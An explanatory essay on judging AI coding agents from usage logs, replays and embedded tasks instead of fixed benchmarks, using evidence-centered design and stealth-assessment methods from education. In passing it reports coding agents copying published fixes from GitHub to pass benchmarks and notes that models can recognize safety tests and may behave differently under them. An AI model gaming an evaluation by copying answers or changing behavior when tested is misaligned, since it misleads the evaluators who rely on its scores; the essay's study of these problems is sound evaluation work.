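# Evaluating AI capabilities from ongoing behavior instead of fixed tests

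## Fixed tests, ongoing behavior and evidence-centered design

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Most of it relies on fixed tests. An evaluator chooses a set of tasks, usually called a benchmark, in advance, gives them to the system in a separate session and counts the successes. Ongoing evaluation judges a system from its behavior in ordinary use, from replays of that use, or from tasks embedded in it. Educational researchers have long worked on a similar choice between examining students and watching them work. Their method for inferring ability from behavior, evidence-centered design (ECD), applies to both approaches.

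Suppose, for example, that a software company wants to know how good a coding agent is. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. The company could run SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, the agent receives the issue's text and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the issue and breaks nothing else. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5%, according to figures R&D World (2026) collected from developers' own documents.

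Or the company could give the agent to its programmers for a month and study the logs. The nearest public equivalent is a collection of almost 18,000 sessions that programmers agreed to share. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-chat* that 59.4% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the users' saved work, and that users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns. Yet a language model that rated each session's success from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of sessions a score of 50 or more.

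These figures come from different models and different months, so the gap between 95.5% and 59.4% means nothing by itself. But the two approaches would yield different numbers even for one model in one month, and the company would still have to decide what each number measured.

### What fixed tests get wrong and right

The best-documented problem with fixed tests is with their answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. One hidden test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash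 could each reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem texts, a sign that these were in the models' training data.

Scores kept rising after that audit. If Anthropic ran all 500 problems, Mythos 5's score of 95.5% means it failed about 23 and passed about 60 of those that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. A stronger model may be better at guessing what a hidden test checks, but a model could also pass because it had already seen the fix, and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

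By then the benchmark was also close to saturation, where scores are too bunched near the top to distinguish models. OpenAI had recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but when it audited that benchmark too, it noted that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder reports that the audit found roughly 30% of the tasks were broken, and that this time OpenAI named no replacement.

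Fixed tests can also leave out common tasks. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, followed by writing new code and debugging at 12.1% each. A benchmark that scores only code changes omits requests for help understanding code. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as a question of content validity, meaning whether an evaluation covers the full scope of its subject or only the part that is easy to measure. OpenAI's researchers add that models can generally recognize safety tests as tests, which may change how they behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues list this problem alongside poor coverage and unrepresentative tasks.

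Fixed tests offer several advantages that a month of logs cannot. Every model faces the same problems from the same starting point, under conditions the evaluator controls. The evaluator should know beforehand what a right answer looks like, and another laboratory can repeat the run. Evaluators can also put a model into situations that ordinary users almost never create. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for replaying real conversations but still leaves rare and severe risks to purpose-built tests, because replays on the scale OpenAI used could not measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

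Logs also have selection problems. About 69% of the SWE-chat data comes from one product, Claude Code, and people who install logging software are probably not typical programmers. Sessions that users abandoned early may be missing from the data. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

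### Constructs, validity and reliability

A *construct* is the unobserved quality that a score is meant to reflect, such as debugging skill, which an evaluator infers from code changes, commands and test results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl for the rule that anyone who interprets a test as a measure of a quality that can't be measured directly must justify that interpretation. It also cites a review in which more than half of the AI benchmarks examined either used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure or didn't define it.

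*Validity* is how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score, so the same score can have high validity for one purpose and low validity for another. Assuming the test data has not leaked, a high score on SWE-bench Verified is fair evidence that a model can fix well-described bugs in a dozen Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it will save a particular team time. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes how people infer a capability from a benchmark score, then infer from that capability that the model will be useful in real work and safe and reliable when deployed. A list of passes and failures cannot confirm any of these inferences.

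*Reliability* is how consistent a score is across repeated or equivalent measurements. If a model solves a problem on some of 64 runs and fails it on others, a single run doesn't reliably show whether it can solve that problem. A highly reliable test can still lack validity. For example, the test that required `get_annotation` would reject the same correct fix every time.

*Capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, while *propensity* is how often it does something in a given range of situations. Any current coding agent can write a clarifying question if told to, but in SWE-chat the agents rarely stopped to ask one. A benchmark that supplies complete instructions gives the agent no reason to ask, so it doesn't measure that propensity. Logs show propensities directly, but they can leave capability unclear. If an agent never does something in a month of use, it may be unable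 to, or it may be that no user wanted it done.

### Evidence-centered design

Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond started evidence-centered design in 1997 at Educational Testing Service, an American test developer, according to a guide by Shute, Kim and Razzouk. They set it out in a 2003 article, *On the Structure of Educational Assessments*. They built on the work of the psychologist Samuel Messick, who had argued that a designer should start from the construct, then ask which behaviors would reveal it, and then which tasks would bring out those behaviors. Test writers often do the reverse, writing questions first and deciding later what the total score means.

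Evidence-centered design treats an assessment as an argument. *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) illustrates this with a court case. The claim is that the defendant stole a red car, and the evidence is testimony from a witness who saw her driving a red car shortly after the theft. A warrant, which is an accepted generalization, connects the evidence to the claim. Rival explanations are possible, such as that a friend had lent her a different red car that day. For a coding agent, the claim is that the agent has debugging skill, the evidence is a change that passed its tests, and the warrant is that passing changes usually come from finding and repairing the fault. The rival explanation is that the agent remembered the published fix.

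ECD turns such an argument into four models: competency, evidence, task and assembly. Shute, in *The Essence of ECD*, illustrates the first three with tennis. The *competency model* (Mislevy's term is student model) defines the qualities the assessment measures and how they relate. For tennis, it might contain footwork, serve and stroke, with stroke divided into forehand and backhand, all contributing to overall skill. Footwork carries the most weight because a good stroke depends on it. A player with an excellent stroke and serve but poor footwork is therefore rated somewhere between low and medium overall.

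The *evidence model* has two parts. Evidence rules turn behavior into scored features, called *observables*. For example, a forehand might earn from 0 to 2 points each for form, control and power. A statistical model determines how much those scores should change the estimate. A player who earns 3 of the 6 points counts as medium on forehand, and that result also changes the estimates for stroke and overall skill, though a single observation leaves a lot of uncertainty.

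The *task model* describes the situations that could produce such evidence. For tennis, a multiple-choice test would be unsuitable, and matches on one kind of court would not be enough. According to Shute and colleagues, Rafael Nadal won about 97% of his matches at the French Open, on clay, and 80% at the US Open, on a hard court, from 2002 to 2010. Someone who watched him only on clay would have overrated him. The *assembly model*, as Mislevy and Riconscente describe it, specifies how many tasks of each kind the assessment needs and how accurate each estimate must be, and therefore when to stop testing.

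In ECD, designers also list what a task demands besides the quality they want to measure. Mislevy and Riconscente want each extra demand removed, assumed or deliberately measured, because otherwise a poor result has two possible causes. For example, the `get_annotation` problem required both debugging skill and a lucky guess at a name, and failing to guess the name counted as a debugging failure.

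Once the models exist, four processes run the assessment. *Stealth Assessments in Digital Learning Environments* (Rahimi, Shute and Almond) compares the models to a blueprint and the processes to a factory.

1. Presentation puts the person into an activity and captures what they do.
2. Evidence identification applies the evidence rules to that record and produces observables.
3. Evidence accumulation combines observables across activities and updates the estimate of each competency.
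4. Activity selection uses the updated estimates to choose what comes next.

The cycle can take weeks, as when a human examiner grades essays, or milliseconds when it runs inside a program. For an AI system in ordinary use, the first three processes apply fairly directly. The product records the system's behavior, a grader (a person, a program or another language model) scores it, and a statistical model combines the scores. The fourth process mostly doesn't apply, because users decide what the system does next.

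A fixed test can follow ECD closely. *ECBD* (2024) adapts ECD to benchmarks for language models, in five modules covering capability, content, adaptation, assembly and evidence. For each module, the benchmark's creators have to describe their design choices, justify them and support the justification with evidence. Analyzing live logs instead of using a benchmark does not ensure that an evaluation follows ECD.

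### Stealth assessment and Physics Playground

*Stealth assessment* applies ECD to activities people do for their own sake, so that they never stop to take a test. Valerie Shute, an education researcher at Florida State University, developed the method. In *The History of Stealth Assessment and a Peek into its Future*, she traces it to Smithtown, a simulated town she built in the mid-1980s where students ran economic experiments, such as raising the price of coffee to see how demand for tea changed. The program counted each time a student changed more than two variables at once before collecting baseline data, and after about four such lapses a coach suggested changing one at a time. Shute learned about ECD when she joined Educational Testing Service in 2001, was using the phrase "stealth assessment" by 2005, first published it in 2009 and set out the idea more fully in 2011.

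Her best-known example is Physics Playground, a computer game that began in 2011 as a project called Newton's Playground. The player has to make a green ball hit a balloon. In sketching levels, the player draws objects that act as simple machines, such as levers, to move the ball. In manipulation levels, the player adjusts quantities such as mass, gravity and air resistance.

The game logs what the player does and when. Scoring rules pick out the actions relevant to physics and turn them into observables. A Bayesian network, a statistical model that revises probabilities as evidence comes in, then updates estimates of the player's competencies. Overall physics understanding is at the top of the network, followed by force and motion, energy, linear momentum and torque, and then by particular principles such as Newton's laws. The network gives, for example, the probabilities that a player's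 grasp of Newton's second law is low, medium or high. The designers also made a table matching game levels to competencies, to make sure the levels covered every competency at a range of difficulties. They later compared the estimates with outside physics tests and found significant correlations.

The word "stealth" is a little misleading. Rahimi and colleagues use it to mean that the assessment doesn't interrupt the learner, and they are happy for students to know about the assessment and see its results. They can be this open because they designed the method for low-stakes uses, where the estimates are used to give a student a hint or an easier level. AI evaluators usually have larger decisions to make, such as whether to release a model or which one to buy, and they may have good reason to keep a model from detecting the test. The 170 studies that Rahimi and colleagues count since 2004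 are encouraging about the technique, but they come overwhelmingly from education and were not about high-stakes decisions on software.

Shute and Rahimi make the central argument for using evidence-centered design (ECD) here in *Evidence-Centered Foundations of Stealth Assessment*. Games produce enormous logs, but a logged action is evidence only if someone has specified beforehand which competency it bears on and has built the situation to make the action informative. Without that, they write, stealth assessment becomes "opportunistic data mining", in which analysts find patterns that nobody can interpret. For example, a player who fails a level may misunderstand the physics, give up easily or be using a clumsy strategy. A count of failures doesn't distinguish these causes, but a model designed in advance to detect each one can.

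In SWE-chat, for example, users kept 65.0% of what agents produced in sessions where agents wrote practically all of the committed code, against 55.9% in sessions where people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues decline to say whether the agents did better work in the first case, because users who leave everything to the agent may check less. The survival rate is precise and comes from a large log, but it could reflect either the quality of the code or the inattention of the user, and more sessions of the same kind would not settle which.

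Still, Shute and Rahimi claim more than their evidence supports. They credit ECD wherever stealth assessment worked well, but they offer no comparison with similar systems built without it, and they have spent their careers developing the method. Shute's own Smithtown is a partial counterexample. It was built without ECD, yet in a study of 530 Air Force recruits, its measures of how students formed and tested hypotheses predicted what they learned better than a test of general intelligence did. Smithtown did have a list of effective and ineffective behaviors, drawn up from earlier research before the program scored anyone, which suggests that reasoning in advance matters more than having ECD's full set of models. Shute and Rahimi also want to add machine learning, and Rahimi and colleagues welcome indicators that analysts discover in the data, as long as a stated theory of the competency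 is used to interpret them.

### Live logs, replays and embedded tasks

For AI systems, evidence of ongoing behavior comes in three forms. *Live logs* are records of real use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses 20,574 of them from 1,639 software projects, each a sequence of user prompts, agent replies and traces of the files edited and commands run. Logs contain the requests people actually make, and new logs keep arriving as the product changes. *AgentPulse* (2026) emphasizes this second advantage, since agents receive frequent updates and a benchmark result describes only the version tested. But logs don't come with correct answers to grade against. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that the truth about whether a deployed system did the right thing may come late or never. They add that a teacher planning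 lessons and a programmer use the same model so differently that an overall average is hard to interpret. Outsiders also often cannot access the logs.

*Replayed conversations* start from the same records. In a procedure OpenAI calls deployment simulation, it takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a new model write a replacement. This works before release and puts both models in the same situation, which live logs almost never do. However, the recorded user cannot react to the new reply, and all the earlier turns were addressed to the old model. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built entirely from recorded coding sessions, falls between a replay and a fixed test. Its material is realistic, but its task list is fixed and published, so it can leak and saturate like any other such list.

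*Embedded tasks* are tasks that the evaluator writes and inserts into ordinary work, such as a planted bug with a known fix in a project where an agent already operates. The levels of Physics Playground are embedded tasks because players experience them simply as the game, while the designer knows what each level can reveal. Like fixed tests, embedded tasks have an answer key and let the evaluator test skills that users seldom call on. They also share two drawbacks with fixed tests, since writing good tasks takes work and the model may recognize them.

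The choice between testing a system and observing its ongoing behavior is therefore separate from the choice between a designed argument and an improvised one. If carefully analyzed logs are compared with a carelessly built benchmark, the benefits of the analysis will be wrongly attributed to the logs. The question is whether applying ECD to logs, replays and embedded tasks makes judgments about deployed AI more valid than fixed benchmarks do, and for which claims.

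## Stating the claim and the competencies behind it

The software company with a month of coding-agent logs could use them to decide whether to let the agent repair bugs overnight unsupervised, buy licenses for the rest of its programmers, or switch to a competitor's product. If a programmer stepped in halfway through a session and finished the job quickly, that is a bad sign for overnight repairs but may be a good sign for buying licenses.

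The company therefore has to choose a decision and state a claim before it examines the logs, as ECD requires. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies validity theory to machine-learning benchmarks, also starts with a specific statement of what the evaluator wants to infer from the scores.

### The argument for one claim

If the company is considering overnight repairs, it needs to know whether the claim "this agent can fix bugs in unfamiliar code without help" is true, but the claim is ambiguous. "Unfamiliar" could mean code the agent has not worked on before or code absent from the model's training data. "Without help" rules out hints from a programmer, but the company also has to decide whether it rules out finding a published fix on the web.

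*Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, 2003) sets out assessment arguments in a form devised by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. It has the claim, data, warrant and rival explanations of the red-car example, plus backing, which is the reason to trust the warrant, and rebuttal evidence, which is evidence for a rival explanation. In one example, a student called Sue solves a logic puzzle, which supports the claim that she is good at analytical reasoning. If she spent less than ten seconds on it, that is rebuttal evidence, because she may have guessed.

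The data are of three kinds, according to Mislevy (2024), in *Sociocognitive and Argumentation Perspectives on Psychometric Modeling in Educational Assessment*: what the person did, the features of the situation, and what the assessor knows about the person's history. A teacher who knows what the class has just studied will read the same answer differently from a stranger. For the coding agent, the whole argument might look like this:

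| Part of the argument | Content for the bug-fixing claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can fix bugs in unfamiliar code without help. |
| Data on performance | In most logged repairs, the agent's change removed the fault and broke nothing else. |
| Data on the situation | The user supplied only a bug report, and the agent could not reach a published fix. |
| Data on history | The project is private, and the agent had not worked on it before. |
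| Warrant | An agent that repeatedly repairs faults under these conditions is usually finding and correcting their causes. |
| Backing | Programmers read a sample of earlier repairs and confirmed that they corrected the causes. |
| Rival explanations | The agent copied a fix, the user pointed out the fault, or the tests were too weak to catch a bad repair. |
| Rebuttal evidence | Network records show a download, or the user's messages name the faulty file. |

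Copying is a realistic worry. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) report that in early runs on SWE-bench Verified with web access, coding agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off the agents' network access. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word on 351 tasks it had solved, and that only 237 of those passes held up once they blocked GitHub. The original score therefore overstated what the model could do alone, but copying a solution didn't prove the model was unable to solve the task, since it could solve about two thirds of those tasks without copying. Only a run without web access could show which tasks those were.

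Failures can also have more than one explanation, as with the unstated requirement in the `get_annotation` test. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 141 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, mainly because of requirements like that one. Similarly, a user in live logs may reject a correct fix because of a preference they never mentioned.

### Four claims that people draw from the same logs

The claim about overnight repairs concerns capability. People often use the same logs to support claims about what the agent usually does, what programmers achieve with it, and what the product is worth.

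Capability and propensity need different statistical treatment, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain. More capability never hurts, so the usual models have the probability of success rise steadily with it. With a propensity, too much can be as harmful as too little. Suppose a system must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, and both a very cautious system and a reckless one will miss it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task an ideal band, from *b*ₗ to *b*ᵤ, and model success as

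P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(a(*b*ᵤ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and A scales the curve to peak at 1 in the middle. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes a standard capability curve.

Asking clarifying questions probably works this way for a coding agent. An agent that asks about everything is not working independently, but one that never asks will sometimes build the wrong thing. In the team's experiments, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on new tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted success better than either alone. However, the researchers deliberately pushed the models toward each extreme and used easy multiple-choice questions written for the purpose, so we don't know how well the method works on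 ordinary coding logs.

Claims about what a user and an agent achieve together require a comparison with the user working alone, and logs of agent use don't contain one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began a larger experiment in August 2025 but considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. METR thinks the measured speedup is therefore probably too low.

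The product's value also depends on prices and consequences, so an agent can be fully capable of a repair and still be a bad purchase. Liu and Han found that for one model, the most expensive of three sets of tools cost 3 to 4 times as much to run as the cheapest on the same tasks.

Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support another. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes a model's benchmark responses, the output of an application built on that model, the work after a human has reviewed it, and the consequences of a policy that relies on it. A legal benchmark and a law firm's own trial may both be sound and still not support a combined conclusion, because the benchmark tested a bare model on supplied texts and the trial tested memos that lawyers had corrected. Reynolds recommends checking whether the studies match in object, population,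 conditions, outcome and period, and asking for separate evidence wherever they don't. Similarly, a high benchmark score and a successful month with programmers could both be valid results without showing that the company's agent can work alone at night.

### The model, its tools and its user

A bare language model produces text and cannot open a file or run a test, so the claim about fixing bugs hardly applies to it. The company has a model inside a *harness*, the software that supplies instructions and tools and trims the conversation when it grows too long.

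Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a gain of 14 to 16 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified when Grok 4 moved from a public harness to its developer's harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% in a minimal harness and 63.2% in one with more tools. But Liu and Han point out that most such comparisons rest on single runs, and that ten runs of the same setup in an earlier study differed by up to 6 points.

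They therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, no harness was consistently best, and switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the agent. Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit the length limit, but it beat one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence than the single-run comparisons, but it covers newer models, so it doesn't show that the earlier gains were noise.

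It is therefore safest to make claims about a named model in a named harness, as Vats and Golev (2026) also recommend in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They found that when different harnesses ran the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. The harness version matters too. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses release more than two updates a day, so a month of logs may mix dozens of versions.

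Adding a user again changes what is being evaluated. Mislevy's 2003 paper discusses a similar problem in tests of conversation, where each speaker's words set the situation for the other. The need for a particular skill, such as switching from formal to informal speech, may never arise. A trained interviewer can create that need, but the conversation is then artificial, and a student may do badly for that reason. If a user in a coding session writes "the bug is in the date parser", the session is still evidence of how well the agent repairs a fault that someone else has found, but it provides little evidence of whether the agent could have found it.

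### A small competency model for bug fixing

To use such partial evidence, the company has to divide bug fixing into sub-skills. A reasonable division is reproducing the fault, locating its cause, repairing it and checking the repair. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) describes a repair that went through all four. The agent reproduced a bug that lost an identifier, inspected the relevant function and made a small change that fixed the reported problem but failed an existing test. It then looked again at how the program created identifiers and wrote a more selective repair that preserved both behaviors.

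Agents differ considerably in at least one of these sub-skills, locating the bug. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) counts a bug as located if the agent changed every file that the developer's fix had changed. By that measure, Codex located 75.25% of bugs, Claude Code 66.09%, Gemini-cli 49.26% and Qwen Code 40.35%. These figures are for 2025 agents, and the measure is rough because a correct repair can involve different files. Still, the measure separates an agent that looked in the wrong place from one that found the fault and repaired it badly.

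In *Getting the First and Second Decimals Right*, Rahimi, Almond and colleagues describe how the designers of Physics Playground built their competency model. The designers read the relevant science standards and asked two experts which behaviors they would expect from strong players but not from weak ones. The experts then specified how the competencies were related, including which were prerequisites for others. For example, a student who doesn't understand momentum will struggle with conservation of momentum. In bug fixing, locating the cause is close to a prerequisite for repairing it, but reproducing the fault is not, because an agent can sometimes spot an error just by reading the code.

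The experts also applied what Rahimi and colleagues call Russell's Rule: each higher level must support at least one claim that the level below does not. A scale of "fair", "good" and "excellent" at locating faults would fail unless someone could say what an excellent agent does that a good one can't. A draft that follows the rule, which experienced programmers would still need to check, might be:

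| Sub-skill | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Reruns a failing test supplied by the user | Writes a failing test from a clear bug report | Works out what triggers the fault from an incomplete report |
| Locate | Finds a fault in the file that the error message names | Traces an error to its cause in another file | Finds a fault that arises only when several components interact |
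| Repair | Removes the reported symptom | Corrects the cause and keeps existing tests passing | Also preserves behavior that no existing test covers |
| Check | Runs the existing tests | Adds tests for cases close to the bug | Revises its diagnosis when a test contradicts it |
| Claim about bug fixing overall | Can fix a bug once someone has shown where it is | Can fix a clearly reported bug with a single cause, without help | Can also fix poorly reported bugs with interacting causes, without help |

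The overall row shows that the company's original claim was ambiguous. If the company sends the agent only clear reports of simple faults, the medium level is enough for overnight repairs. If the agent will handle every report that arrives, the company needs evidence for the high level.

Evidence of a skill has to come from bugs that require that skill. Mislevy's 2024 article describes a city-simulation game that assesses systems thinking on a five-level scale. At level 2, students can explain one cause with one effect, and at level 4 they can relate several causes to several effects. In one challenge, designed to require level 4, students must cut a city's pollution without losing its power supply or commerce. A simpler challenge could not have distinguished the two levels. Similarly, we cannot tell whether an agent's skill is medium or high from a month of logs that contain only simple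 bugs.

Mislevy also warns analysts not to treat a construct, which is part of their own model, as a well-defined thing inside the student. This applies at least as much to an AI system, whose strengths may not divide up as a human programmer's do. Shute adds that a model with too few competencies gives vague results, while one with too many is complex and expensive to build. Four sub-skills are probably enough for one decision about overnight repairs, but a developer trying to improve the agent would want more.

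### An earlier transfer to fixed tests

Stating the use first is also the rule in *ECBD*, the 2024 adaptation of ECD to fixed benchmarks. A benchmark's creators begin by stating which systems they want to test, who will use the results and how those users should interpret them. They then work through the five modules:

- The capability module defines what the benchmark measures and connects it to the intended use.
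- The content module provides a pool of test items that can produce evidence of those capabilities.
- The adaptation module sets how to prompt or train each system, so that a poor response to one prompt format doesn't look like a lack of ability.
- The assembly module selects items from the pool and considers whether they provide enough evidence.
- The evidence module scores each response and combines the scores.

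The researchers turned the modules into a worksheet of 20 questions and applied it to three benchmarks. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions from real users, SuperGLUE combines eight datasets on language understanding, and HELM is a broader evaluation that began with 15 datasets. All three were vague about their intended use, and HELM explicitly left the interpretation of results to its users.

Every module had gaps. SuperGLUE treated "causal reasoning" as part of general language understanding without defining it or explaining the connection. HELM reused BoolQ's questions to measure social bias, among other things, without arguing that the questions could reveal it. Neither BoolQ nor SuperGLUE specified how to adapt models to the test, so two laboratories could get different scores for the same model. HELM capped each dataset at 1,000 items but did not fully explain how it chose them. When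 the three papers justified their scoring methods at all, they mostly called them standard or cited earlier work.

These findings come only from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and a missing justification doesn't prove that a score is wrong. The researchers also leave open whether the worksheet helps people build better benchmarks. Reynolds notes that the method addresses the evidence inside a benchmark, not inferences from the benchmark to real work. Most of the method would still transfer to logs; for instance, the harness belongs in the adaptation module.

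### Records that someone collected for another purpose

Logs may have been collected for a purpose other than evaluation, a problem that purpose-built benchmarks usually avoid. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in automated driving. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, the moments when the automated system gave up control or the test driver took over. Ranking companies by disengagements per mile can mislead because each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. The reports also left out some testing, including tests outside California, on private roads and in simulation. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons.

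Some federal crash reports are incomplete or unverified, and several can describe the same crash. The reports also omit the number of miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are safer. Lin and colleagues regard a study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo, the robotaxi company, as stronger evidence because it measures crashes per mile and compares that rate with estimates for human drivers. But the comparison applies only to similar roads and conditions, and it depended on data that Waymo controlled.

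One proposal is an "evaluation contract", to be written before anyone interprets the records. It states the capability in question, the number of opportunities for success or failure, the conditions the claim covers, how the events were recorded, and who had access to the data and chose the comparison. A count of user interruptions in coding logs also needs such a contract. One agent's users may interrupt it less often than another's because it makes fewer mistakes, because they give it easier tasks, or because they are not watching.

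*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* is a position paper with no new data, and nobody has yet tried the contract. Its own Waymo example shows that operational records can support a comparison once someone adds the mileage and a suitable human benchmark, so the original purpose of the data matters less than what they include. Lin and colleagues want developers to plan the evaluation before deployment because some information can't be recovered later. For overnight repairs, the company should record from the first day which hints users gave, which web pages the agent opened, which version of the harness was running, and which bugs programmers chose not to give the agent.

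## Scoring logged behavior as evidence

The company has stated its claim and divided bug fixing into four sub-skills, but its logs contain only events, such as commands, file edits and messages. The company needs rules for turning these events into observables. The rules must specify which stretch of log to score, what behavior to look for and which sub-skill that behavior is evidence of.

### Where a task begins and ends

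Each level in Physics Playground is a task, so the boundaries between tasks are obvious. For each level, the game logs the start time, time spent, number of objects drawn, number of restarts and whether the player solved it (Wang, Shute and Moore, 2015, *Lessons Learned and Best Practices of Stealth Assessment*). The same team had more trouble with Portal 2, a commercial game whose built-in log recorded every event by the millisecond. A single moment of play filled about 50 lines, and the researchers never obtained a complete key to the codes. They extracted much less evidence than they had planned.

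Coding logs are divided into sessions, which don't always correspond to single tasks. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agent activity on GitHub, contains 363,624 tasks and 635,886 sessions, or about 1.75 sessions per task. If an agent fails to fix a bug in two sessions and succeeds in a third, its success rate is about 33% when scored by session and 100% when scored by task. A single session can also include several unrelated tasks.

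For overnight repairs, the natural unit is the bug report. A task could begin when the agent receives the report, end when the company accepts a fix or gives up, and include every session in between. The company also has to decide how to score a fix that someone reverts a week later, and should do so before seeing which agent the rule favors.

### Writing a rule for each behavior

The designers of Physics Playground asked experts how strong and weak players would differ, and the experts gave specific answers. In an example from Rahimi and colleagues, a player who realizes that the ball needs more energy to reach a balloon above it will draw a springboard or a lever, so the observable is whether the player drew one.

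The program then had to recognize these machines in freehand drawings. It classifies a drawn object as a pendulum if the object meets four conditions:

- It touched the ball.
- It has a pin fixing it to another object.
- It rotated more than 20 degrees.
- Its rotational velocity was not zero.

The original log didn't contain enough information to apply such rules, so the designers had to add a classification system to the game engine.

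Other rules were simpler. Players earned a gold coin for an efficient solution (for example, one that used fewer than a set number of objects), a silver coin for any other solution and no coin for quitting. Time spent on a level had little value as evidence in pilot tests, although it had seemed an obvious observable. Rahimi and colleagues don't explain why, but a slow player could be confused, careful or distracted. Time was useful for measuring persistence in the same game, where Wang and colleagues used the time players spent on levels they never solved. The time a coding agent spends on a repair is probably weak evidence of debugging skill, since it also depends on the speed of the model and the length of the test suite.

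Many observables should be ratios instead of raw counts. In *Plants vs. Zombies 2*, iceberg lettuce freezes an approaching zombie, but a snapdragon breathes fire and melts the ice. Wang and colleagues therefore treated planting lettuce in front of a snapdragon as poor use of tools. They divided the number of badly placed lettuces by the number planted. A raw count would have penalized players who planted more lettuce. A ratio of up to 0.25 counts as "very good", up to 0.50 as "good", up to 0.75 as "ok" and anything higher as "poor".

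A clear rule can also miss the behavior it is meant to detect. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, investigated unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. They suspected that models were refusing to do the work, so they searched for messages containing "dangerous", "not able" or "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but when they read the transcripts, they saw that models refused in many ways and that some clear refusals contained none of the keywords. They advise reading a sample of logs before settling on a rule, including successes that took suspiciously few steps, since those may involve a shortcut.

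The company could write a rule like the one for pendulums to decide whether an agent reproduced a fault. The agent must have run a command before its first edit to the code, the command must have failed, the failure must match the symptom in the bug report, and the same command must succeed once the accepted fix is in place. A program can check all of these conditions except whether the failure matches the report, which a person or a language model would probably have to check.

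### A Q-matrix for bug fixing

A *Q-matrix* is a table with a row for each observable and a column for each competency. In its simplest form, a cell contains 1 if the observable is evidence of that competency and 0 if it isn't. Physics Playground's designers used a variant with a row for each level, where 1 marked the level's primary competency and 2 a secondary one. When they counted the entries in each column, they found too few levels on Newton's third law and built more.

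Here is a small Q-matrix for the bug-fixing agent, with 1 and 2 used in the same way:

| Observable | Reproduce | Locate | Repair | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent triggered the reported fault before editing the program (no = 0, yes = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before the user named a file, the agent identified the faulty code (no = 0, right file = 1, right function = 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent's change removed the fault and passed tests the agent had not seen (no = 0, yes = 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
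| After its last edit, the agent tested its change (no = 0, ran existing tests = 1, also added tests for similar cases = 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third row has two entries because a repair can fail through poor locating or poor repairing. The second row helps to distinguish the two causes. Reproducing, repairing and checking each depend on a single observable, so the company would want more rows before relying on these scores.

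The company should leave a cell blank when the agent had no opportunity to show the behavior. If the user supplied a failing test, for example, the first row gives no evidence about whether the agent could have reproduced the fault from a description. Scoring it as 0 would penalize the agent for having a helpful user.

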